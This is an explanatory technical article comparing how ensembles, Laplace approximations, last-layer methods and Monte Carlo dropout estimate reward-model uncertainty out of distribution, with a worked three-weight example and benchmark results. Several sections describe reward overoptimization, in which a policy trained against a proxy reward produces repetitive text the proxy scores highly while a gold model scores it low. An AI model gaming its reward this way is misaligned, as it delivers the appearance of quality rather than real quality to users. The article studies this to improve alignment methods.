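# How well reward-model uncertainty tracks error out of distribution: Laplace, last-layer and dropout methods versus deep ensembles

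## Reward models, their errors and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model that merely continues text into an assistant. This training involves far more responses than people could read, so the reward model's scores replace human judgments. The scores are least reliable on out-of-distribution (OOD) responses, meaning those unlike the reward model's training data. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the uncertainty of each score, using ensembles of several reward models, Laplace approximations, last-layer methods or Monte Carlo dropout, so that they can distrust a high score when its uncertainty is also high. This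 works only if the uncertainty is large where the score is wrong, which is hard to achieve.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Tens of thousands of such picks make up the reward model's training data. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful.

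Turning picks into scores takes an assumption about how preference depends on reward. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B, given prompt x, to

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

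Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make the observed picks as probable as possible. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods, states the loss in its standard form, where y⁺ is the response the person picked, y⁻ the one they rejected, and n the number of comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

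A comparison adds about 0.13 to the summed loss if the picked response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss, so they change the weights the most.

Only differences between rewards enter this formula. Adding the same constant to every reward for a given prompt does not change the loss, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. A reward of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward models trained on the same data can have different zero points. Measuring how much several models disagree requires dealing with this first. Eisenstein and colleagues did so by adding a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

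Reward models rarely start from random weights. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with a language model that could already write summaries. They added a linear head, a final layer that outputs one number, a weighted sum of the network's internal features, and then fine-tuned the model on comparisons. Their full dataset had 64,832 comparisons and their larger reward model had 6.7 billion parameters, so many different settings of the weights will fit the comparisons about equally well but may disagree on other inputs.

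### Two ways of using the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model, or policy, writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely in the first place. Ziegler and colleagues warn that doing this without a constraint leads to incoherent text, and the usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it began. The quantity it maximizes is then

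$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting policy and β the price. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In plain words, it is the distance the policy has travelled from its starting point. It is zero when both policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one would hardly ever have written. (It is not a distance in the strict geometric sense, since swapping the two policies changes the number.) Best-of-n sampling moves away from the starting policy too, further as n grows.

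Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and close to the reward model's training data. But it penalizes unlikely responses equally whether they are good or bad, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that it does not correct the reward model's errors. Developers want the policy to change when they can be confident of an improvement, and a trustworthy uncertainty estimate would let them penalize selectively.

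### A split vote and an unfamiliar response

There are two quite different reasons to be unsure which of two responses people would prefer.

Suppose a hundred raters compare two decent summaries and split 50 to 50. The correct difference in reward is zero, so a reward model that predicts zero has made no error. Another thousand raters would only confirm the split. This randomness in the labels is called aleatoric uncertainty, and preference data contains a lot of it. When researchers on the Ziegler project each chose the best of four responses, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

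Now suppose one of the two responses is of a kind absent from the training comparisons, such as text that repeats one phrase for half a page. Raters might all agree on which response is better, but the reward model's score for the unfamiliar one is an extrapolation, and another run of the same training could have produced a very different score. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data.

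A single score cannot tell these cases apart. Say that for the split vote, every reward function consistent with the data gives a difference of 0, while for the unfamiliar pair half of them give +3 and half give −3. Averaged over those functions, the predicted preference is 50% in both cases. What separates the two is a decomposition that *RewardUQ* sets out, with Y the label (1 or 0) and θ the weights:

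$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big)$$

The total variance is 0.25 for both pairs. For the split vote the epistemic term, which comes before the plus sign, is zero. For the unfamiliar pair it is about 0.20, or four fifths of the total. Under the plain Bradley–Terry assumption all the label noise sits in the final coin flip, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. (Some researchers do add noise to the reward as well.)

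The textbook account, as in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), treats epistemic uncertainty as the part that can be reduced. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) qualifies this with a small construction in which more data helps only if it comes from the right region. Every training example comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In another region, the label equals a hidden bit. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the bit, but one observation from the second reveals it. The same should hold for reward models. Another million comparisons between ordinary responses could leave the reward of repetitive text as uncertain as before, whereas a modest batch that included such text could determine it.

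### The posterior, and why nobody has it

The phrase "every reward function consistent with the data" has an exact version, the posterior. It is a probability distribution over reward functions after seeing the comparisons, and Bayes' rule defines it:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

Each setting of the weights θ defines one reward function. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities that this function assigns to the choices people made. The prior p(θ) describes which weights seemed plausible beforehand, and is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The epistemic uncertainty about a response's reward is the spread of that reward under the posterior.

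Turning the right-hand side of the ∝ into probabilities requires dividing it by its total over every possible setting of the weights. That total has a closed form for a linear model with Gaussian noise, but not for a deep network with a logistic likelihood. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) calls the computation "usually intractable". The paper used a very small reward model with 70 million parameters. Trying only ten values for each parameter would mean 10^70,000,000 settings, each requiring a pass over the comparisons.

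All the practical methods replace the posterior with something easier to compute. Researchers working with large networks also have no true posterior to check the substitute against.

### Fixed shift and optimization pressure

A reward model can end up scoring inputs outside its training distribution because somebody applies it to a new dataset, which is a fixed shift, or because a search procedure selects outputs with high scores, which is optimization pressure. Stiennon and colleagues tested both and got very different results.

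They trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested them on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with human labelers 66.5% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the shift did little harm. They also trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, weakening the KL penalty from one policy to the next, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

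Best-of-n sampling can cause the same problem. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. As n grew, accuracy rose to 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% by n = 512. Increasing n only adds candidates, so accuracy would not have fallen with a perfect scorer.

Part of the explanation is plain statistics. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z. Picking the highest score selects for both. If X and Z are Gaussian with mean zero, the expected true reward of a response with score s is

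$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, on average half of a high score is noise. The true reward still rises with the score, only more slowly, so this kind of noise cannot explain a fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to leaving the training distribution. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

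Accuracy on held-out comparisons does little to predict this. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the behaviour of some starting policy. Under this definition, the two rewards can differ without limit on behaviour that the starting policy rarely produces, and optimization moves the policy toward such behaviour.

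The same asymmetry applies to uncertainty estimates. Under a fixed shift, the test responses are chosen without regard to the reward model, so an estimate that is right most of the time will flag most of the errors and miss only a few. Under optimization pressure, the search favors responses with a high score and low estimated uncertainty, which include the overrated responses that the estimate fails to flag.

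Suppose, for illustration, that one response in a hundred is badly overrated and that the uncertainty estimate catches 99% of those. The estimate would look excellent on a fixed test set, but one response in ten thousand would still be overrated and undetected. Suppose also that such a response outscores all the accurately rated ones. With best-of-16 sampling, the chance that the candidates include one is 0.16%. With 12,500 candidates, the number that Yang and colleagues drew for each prompt, it is about 71%. Reinforcement learning can be worse, because it makes the undetected responses more common.

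### 7.1 and −0.9

Yang and colleagues show a response from a policy that was over-optimized with reinforcement learning. The prompt was a request for an example of a company that gives back to the community, but the response doesn't include one. It begins with stiff sentences about donations and sponsorships, then becomes repetitive, with phrases such as "ensure quality and quality and ensure integrity and quality".

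The proxy reward model, which training optimized against, scored this text at 7.1. The gold reward model, a larger network that stands in for true human preference, scored it at −0.9. The two models may not share a zero point, so the eight-point gap is a poor measure of how much they disagree. The direction of the disagreement is clear enough, because during training the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed after a few thousand steps.

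The proxy reward model made this mistake because it was extrapolating. Its training pairs came from an ordinary fine-tuned model, which presumably produced little or no text of this kind. Raters would agree about this response, so aleatoric uncertainty does not explain the error.

An uncertainty estimate could have helped only if it was large on this particular text. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that if the posterior over a response's reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², a cautious developer should optimize μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the KL coefficient from before. If σ² were the same for every response, the penalty would lower all scores equally and change no ranking. If σ² were small on the looping text, its score of 7.1 would barely drop. They stress that the penalty is useful only if σ² tracks true epistemic uncertainty,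 and an ordinary reward model provides no σ² at all. For any method that does provide one, the question is whether σ² rises where the error rises.

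## How ensembles, Laplace approximations and dropout each compute an uncertainty

Four methods estimate the uncertainty σ of a reward model's score, each using a different substitute for the posterior. An ensemble uses several separately trained reward models. A Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian around one trained model, either over many of the weights or over the final layer alone. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps one model and switches off random units. The four can give similar values of σ on familiar inputs but very different values on unfamiliar ones. A reward model with three weights is enough to show this, and its true posterior is easy to compute.

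### A reward model with three weights

Let the reward be a weighted sum of three features of a prompt and response, each either 0 or 1:

$$r = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + w_3 z_3$$

Feature 1 is 1 if the response answers the question. Feature 2 is 1 if the prompt is about medicine. Feature 3 is 1 if the response keeps repeating one phrase. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and precision 1. Precision is one divided by the variance, so each weight has a standard deviation of 1 before training.

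In 100 training comparisons, exactly one of the two responses answers the question, and raters pick that response 90 times. Both responses in a comparison reply to the same prompt, so feature 2 never differs between them. Feature 3 is always 0 because the training data contains no repetitive responses.

Training minimizes the summed Bradley–Terry loss plus half the square of each weight, which is the prior's share. At the minimum, the first weight satisfies

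$$100\,\sigma(w_1) + w_1 = 90$$

which gives w₁ ≈ 1.99. (Without the prior it would be log 9, or about 2.20.) The comparisons put no pressure on the other two weights, so the prior holds both at 0.

In the true posterior, computed here by numerical integration, w₁ has a standard deviation of about 0.30. The third weight still has a standard deviation of 1 because the data contain no information about it. A good method should therefore assign fairly low uncertainty to the value of answering the question and quite high uncertainty to the value of repetition.

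### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, a developer trains K reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights of the newly added parts and the order of the data. Each model then scores the response, and the ensemble's reward and uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation of those scores:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

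The standard deviation across a small ensemble is a noisy estimate of the true spread. With five members and Gaussian rewards, it is typically off by about a third.

In the three-weight example, suppose every member trains on the same 100 comparisons until the loss stops falling. The loss has only one minimum in w₁, so all the members reach the same value and their spread is 0, even though 100 comparisons leave some uncertainty about w₁. Some developers instead train each member on its own resample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. With no prior term in the loss, this gives a spread of about 0.36, which is near the right answer.

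Resampling does not help on feature 3. The gradient for w₃ is zero throughout training, so each member keeps its starting value. The ensemble's uncertainty about a repetitive response is therefore the standard deviation of the starting weights, whether that is 0.01 or 1. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, would remove even this uncertainty.

A deep network's loss has many minima, so ensemble members trained on the same data end up in different ones, though how much they differ is left to chance. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large evaluation of Bayesian methods, treats an ensemble as an approximate posterior made of a few isolated points and describes the approach as "basically hoping that the members converge to different posterior modes".

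Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ensembles have no source of uncertainty beyond the observed data, so they add a prior. Each member gets its own random draw from the prior, trains on its own slightly noisy copy of the labels, and is penalized for moving away from its draw. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, they prove that each member is an exact sample from the posterior. The proof does not extend to deep networks, where they offer the method on the grounds that it is at least correct in the linear case.

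*RewardUQ*'s ensemble loss has a similar term, which pulls each member's weights towards that member's own random starting point. In the example, if the starting weights were drawn from the prior, this would keep a spread of 1 on feature 3. That spread still comes from a number the developer chose, as it does in the true posterior.

### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It uses the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, which measures how much the fit worsens when a weight changes slightly. The less the fit worsens, the wider the range of plausible values for that weight.

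*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) describes how to compute a Laplace approximation. Ordinary training with weight decay already finds the peak of the posterior, θ̂, because weight decay is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. A second-order Taylor expansion around θ̂ then approximates the loss as a quadratic, which corresponds to a Gaussian distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss, including the prior.

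For w₁ in the example, the second derivative is 100 × 0.88 × 0.12 from the data plus 1 from the prior, or about 11.6. The standard deviation is 1/√11.6 ≈ 0.29, compared with the true value of 0.30. For w₃ the data contributes nothing, so the second derivative is 1 and the standard deviation is the same as the prior's.

A real reward model is not linear in its weights, so two further approximations come in. Write g(x,y) for the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights, at θ̂. For a comparison i, let dᵢ be the gradient for the picked response minus the gradient for the rejected one, and pᵢ the model's predicted probability of the pick. The usual stand-in for the curvature is

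$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

where λ is the prior precision. Unlike the exact second-derivative matrix of a deep network, this one always has an inverse that is a valid covariance. A comparison the model considers a toss-up has a factor p(1−p) of 0.25, and one it predicts with 95% confidence has a factor of about 0.05, so near-certain comparisons tighten the posterior much less.

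The method then treats the network as linear in its weights near θ̂, which makes the reward Gaussian too:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)] \approx g(x,y)^{\top} H^{-1} g(x,y)$$

The variance is large if the response's reward depends on combinations of weights that the training comparisons constrained only weakly. An alternative is to sample whole sets of weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each, but Daxberger and colleagues note that it can perform poorly with this kind of curvature matrix.

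The Gaussian describes the neighbourhood of one solution, so it cannot represent a quite different network that fits the comparisons equally well, which an ensemble might find. Far from the data, the variance depends mostly on λ. With λ = 4 instead of 1, the standard deviation on feature 3 would be 0.5. Developers often choose λ by maximizing an estimate of how probable the training data is under the model, so a value that suits familiar features largely determines the uncertainty about unfamiliar ones.

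### Fitting the curvature matrix into memory

H has one row and one column per weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it is too large to compute or store. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2023) therefore introduced Laplace-LoRA, which treats only a small set of weights as uncertain.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model while training only a small fraction of the usual number of weights. It keeps each large pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin, trainable matrices. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have about 65,000 between them. At that rank, LoRA trains roughly 6 million weights in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

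Even so, H would have 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA drops the correlations between layers, which leaves one block per layer, and writes each block as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one summarizing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a thin LoRA matrix, one of the two is tiny, but the other is still 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the pretrained weight matrix. Storing it in full would cancel the memory that LoRA saves in training, so the method keeps a low-rank version. Keeping only the diagonal of H did not consistently improve results in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the correlations between weights matter.

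The 2024 reward-model paper by Yang and colleagues applies this to a reward model after training, with the Bradley–Terry model as the likelihood. The reward itself does not change. Each response gains a variance, from the formula above with g and H restricted to the LoRA weights. (Both papers print the prior term with the wrong sign. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, has the covariance right, as the inverse of the data term plus λI.)

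### The last layer alone, and its blind spot

A more drastic saving is to treat only the final linear head as uncertain. The reward is then θᵀz, where z is the vector of features that the rest of the network computes. Its gradient with respect to θ is simply z, so the uncertainty becomes

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i^{+}-z_i^{-})(z_i^{+}-z_i^{-})^{\top}$$

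The three-weight example is a model of this kind, with a diagonal H whose entries are 11.6, 1 and 1. A response that both answers the question and repeats itself has a standard deviation of √(1/11.6 + 1), or 1.04.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used this version on a reward model built from a 70-million-parameter network. Its head had about 512 parameters, so they could compute H exactly. *RewardUQ* uses a common shortcut that leaves out the factors p(1−p), which lets a developer update H by addition as new comparisons arrive. In the example, the shortcut understates the uncertainty on feature 1. It turns 11.6 into 101, which lowers the standard deviation on that feature from 0.29 to 0.10, while the standard deviation on feature 3 stays at 1.

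The larger problem is that the last-layer approximation assumes the network computes its features correctly for every input. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes the approximation as a Gaussian over the final layer multiplied by an infinitely narrow spike on every earlier weight, so it includes no uncertainty about those weights.

Suppose the three features come from a network that was trained without any looping text. It maps "ensure quality and quality and ensure integrity" to the features (1, 0, 0), as it would a fluent answer. The head then gives a reward of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 0.29, the same as for a good answer, because the formula depends only on z and nothing in z is unusual. If the network had set feature 3 to 1, the formula would have given a larger standard deviation.

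An ensemble of heads on one frozen network has the same blind spot, and so does dropout applied just before the head. Laplace-LoRA covers adapters in all layers, so it can respond to some differences that never reach z, but it still treats the pretrained weights as certain. Eisenstein and colleagues make the general point about uncertainty sets computed by formula: they account for the finite sample of preferences but not for uncertainty in the pretrained representations. (Members of a fine-tuned ensemble also share their pretraining, so their errors can coincide.)

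These methods can also give false alarms. If feature 3 had stood for something harmless, such as a reply in Welsh, its standard deviation would still be 1. The methods measure how weakly the comparisons constrain a reward, which is related to its error but not the same.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step, so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them. Normally developers switch it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The model scores the same response T times with different random units missing, and the mean and variance of the T scores serve as the prediction and its uncertainty. (For regression they also add a constant for noise in the labels.)

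The Bayesian justification for dropout starts with a family of approximate posteriors in which each weight matrix has randomly zeroed columns, since zeroing a column has the same effect as dropping a unit. The goal is to find the member of this family with the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that defines a distribution over functions. The quantity to minimize has one term for the fit to the data, averaged over random masks, and one for the distance from the prior. A single random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and weight decay approximates the second. Ordinary dropout training was therefore already doing approximate Bayesian inference, and repeated scoring extracts information that developers had been discarding.

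What does it give in the example? Implementations scale up the surviving units to keep the average unchanged. With dropout rate p, the variance of a linear head's reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (w_j z_j)^2$$

Dropout at a rate of 0.1, applied to the fitted head, gives feature 1 a standard deviation of 1.99/3, or about 0.66. Feature 3 gets 0 because its weight is 0, so dropping it changes nothing. This reverses the true posterior's ordering, since dropout assigns the most uncertainty to feature 1, which raters judged 100 times, and none to feature 3, which they never judged.

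More data makes the dropout estimate slightly worse. With 10,000 comparisons and the same 90% win rate, w₁ rises to about 2.19 as the prior's influence fades. The Laplace standard deviation falls to about 0.03, but the dropout standard deviation rises to about 0.73.

| Method, in the three-weight example | Feature 1, 100 comparisons | Feature 1, 10,000 comparisons | Feature 3, never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
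| Laplace approximation | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Ensemble with resampled comparisons, no weight decay | about 0.36 | 0.03 | spread of the starting weights |

The main objection to reading dropout as Bayesian inference is that the formula does not include the number of comparisons. A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but Osband and colleagues prove that, for any network, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged if the dropout rate and the regularizer stay fixed. Later work chooses the dropout rate from the data, which helps, though Osband and colleagues note that this does not guarantee how close the result is to exact inference.

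Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derived the dropout variance of a one-layer linear network and trained networks to check it. With 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2, the predicted variance was 0.050. They measured 0.058 on training data with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 on data with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 roughly quadrupled the prediction. Their formula also makes the variance proportional to the square of the output, so in a reward model a high-scoring response would look uncertain merely because it scores high. In a small nonlinear network, the variance also depended on where the bias term was. When the bias term was in the last layer and the data were noisy around a constant value, training set the weights to zero and the bias to that constant, which left no dropout variance.

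A developer can rescale the dropout uncertainty to correct its overall size, but rescaling doesn't fix its ordering across responses, which is wrong in the example. Nonlinear networks can do better. When Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on atmospheric CO₂ measurements, the dropout uncertainty far beyond the data correctly indicated that the predictions were unreliable. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) describes a less favourable test, with a hole in the middle of the training data. An ordinary Gaussian process became more uncertain inside the hole, but the dropout variance stayed flat across it, even though the dropout model's errors there were large.

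*RewardUQ* applies dropout to a policy instead of a separate reward model. If a policy π is optimal for some reward under the KL penalty, that reward can be read back off the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here β is the KL coefficient, π₀ is the starting policy, and Z(x) is a normalizing factor. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as does feature 2. Applying random masks to the network's final features gives several versions of π, each of which gives a reward.

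### The constant that comparisons never fix

Feature 2 depends only on the prompt, so w₂ adds the same amount to the rewards of both responses in a comparison. That amount is a simple example of the constant that comparisons cannot determine, which Eisenstein and colleagues write as C(x) because it may differ from prompt to prompt.

The Laplace approximation gives both w₂ and w₃ a standard deviation of 1. The reward for a response that answers a medical question, with features (1, 1, 0), therefore has a standard deviation of 1.04. But the difference between that reward and the reward for a response to the same prompt that does not answer has a standard deviation of only 0.29. Nearly all the uncertainty about the single reward comes from w₂, which does not affect the choice between responses to the same prompt.

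Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the uncertainty. In the example, subtracting a multiple of the variance leaves the ranking unchanged, because feature 2 adds exactly 1 to the variance of every response to a medical prompt. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation can change the ranking, because taking the square root shrinks the gap between responses. Among responses that answer the question, the repetitive one should have a standard deviation 0.75 higher than the others. For a medical prompt the gap is only 0.40, so the penalty on the repetitive response is just over half as strong as it should be. *RewardUQ* has a similar problem when it bounds a preference by comparing the top of one reward's interval with the bottom of the other's. This adds the two rewards' uncertainties together, which counts the shared constant twice when it should cancel.

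For ensembles the problem can be worse. Suppose one member scores three responses to a prompt at 5, 4 and 3, and another scores them at 0, −1 and −2. The two members agree on the ranking and on the gaps between responses, yet the standard deviation of their scores is about 3.5 on every response. A developer who takes the lowest score across members to be cautious would use only the second member's scores on this prompt, and perhaps only the first's on the next. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and minimum meaningless in this situation.

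Written out, their penalty on the sum of each pair's rewards is

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

Here η is a small positive number. The term would move the first member's scores of 5 and 4 to 0.5 and −0.5, and the second member's scores of 0 and −1 to the same values, so the two members would no longer disagree. In the three-weight example, if all the prompts are medical, the term moves w₂ to about −1. The response that answers then scores about +1 and its rival about −1, and the bonus for answering stays at about 2.

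This is a convention and adds no knowledge. Agreement about the zero point also depends on how closely a new prompt matches the training prompts, since the network has to extrapolate C(x) like everything else. *RewardUQ* uses the same term in its ensembles and describes it as a step that practitioners often overlook. A Laplace approximation can avoid the problem by computing the variance of a reward difference directly, using the same formula with g(x,A) − g(x,B) in place of g. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic, do not have the problem.

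### What each method costs

| Method | Training | Extra memory | Scoring one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of K full models | K runs | K − 1 further models | K forward passes |
| Ensemble of K LoRA adapters | K fine-tuning runs | K − 1 small adapters | K forward passes |
| Laplace-LoRA | one run, plus a pass over the data | compressed curvature blocks | one forward and one backward pass |
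| Last-layer Laplace | one run, plus a pass over the data | one matrix | one forward pass and a small matrix product |
| MC dropout | one run with dropout on | none | T forward passes, or T runs of the head if dropout sits just before it |

For an ordinary reward model, the compute used for scoring matters more than the compute used for training, because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning call the model on every candidate. An ensemble of K models multiplies the compute for each call by K. Daxberger and colleagues found that ensembles and two other Bayesian methods took two to five times as long as a single network in both training and prediction, while last-layer Laplace added almost no time.

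Yang and colleagues timed Laplace-LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on one dataset took 8,287 seconds alone and 8,442 seconds with the curvature computation. Across six datasets the extra time ranged from 2% to 14%, although they computed the curvature ten times per run and once would have been enough. Memory rose by 1% to 5%. These figures exclude the time and memory needed for scoring. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Laplace-LoRA needs the gradient g for each new input, which requires a backward pass through the model every time.

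*RewardUQ* tested last-layer Laplace and ensembles of heads on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but stopped at 4 billion for LoRA ensembles and dropout because they require more compute. The methods tested on the largest models are therefore the ones that don't account for uncertainty in the features.

### General benchmarks under dataset shift

Researchers compared these methods on images and text well before anyone applied them to reward models. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers and then degraded or replaced the test data. Every method's uncertainty became less reliable as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration under shift. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five members gave most of the benefit. Dropout usually did worse than ensembles. In 2023,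 *Beyond Deep Ensembles* still reported that most researchers considered ensembles the state of the art.

Laplace approximations entered these comparisons later, and Daxberger and colleagues found them competitive. On rotated digits and corrupted photographs, last-layer Laplace was about as well calibrated as an ensemble, and a variant chosen for robustness to shift did better. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on images from elsewhere. The plain network's average confidence on those images was 76.1%, compared with 65.4% for the ensemble and 55.7% for the robust Laplace variant. But an uncertainty penalty on rewards needs confidence to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and Laplace barely improved that. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the plain network scored 92.1, the Laplace variant 92.4 and the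 ensemble 94.0. Laplace had mostly lowered confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language models in 2023. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on elementary science questions and tested it on university-level and professional subjects. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On health questions it was 34.2 percentage points for the plain model, 33.5 for dropout, 33.5 for last-layer Laplace, 31.0 for an ensemble of three LoRA models and 17.9 for Laplace-LoRA, which covers all the LoRA layers. On law questions the improvement was smaller, from 35.2 for the plain model to 24.7 for Laplace-LoRA.

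Some of that gain may again come from a general drop in confidence. In a separate test on familiar data, the same researchers tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. On one set of pronoun puzzles, it cut the calibration error from 30.8 to 12.8, while Laplace-LoRA reached 7.8. On a set of science questions, temperature scaling did better, with an error of 4.6 against 7.5 for Laplace-LoRA. Because temperature scaling applies the same number to every question, that number carries no information about which questions are unfamiliar. A low calibration error therefore does not show that a method can identify unfamiliar questions.

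*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over the adapters during fine-tuning, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. Its calibration gains were largest under distribution shift, while methods applied after training, which include Laplace approximations, remained effective for small shifts. The paper's benchmarks cover commonsense reasoning, language modelling and mathematics, and it leaves RLHF to future work.

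## How uncertainty is checked when the true posterior is unknown

Checking a method on the reward model with three weights was easy because computing the true posterior took only a numerical integral. Nobody can compute the posterior of a reward model built on a language model, so researchers use indirect checks. Some optimize against the reward model and have a larger model judge the results. Others use held-out comparisons to test whether the uncertainty estimates are the right size, or at least whether they are larger where the errors are larger. A method can pass one of these checks and fail another.

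### The closest anyone has come to a true posterior

The most faithful method for large networks is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It simulates a particle moving over the posterior density and records its positions, which in the long run are samples from the true posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run HMC on a 20-layer image classifier and a small text model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes over the training data. In 2025, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* still described this as the largest experiment of its kind, so running HMC on reward models with billions of weights is far from feasible.

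Izmailov and colleagues knew of no earlier test of whether the popular approximations match the true posterior of a practical network. Ensembles did not match it, although their predictions came closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. A method can therefore do well on benchmarks without approximating the posterior well. Even a perfect match would not guarantee useful uncertainty, since the HMC networks were good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but made surprisingly poor predictions on shifted data.

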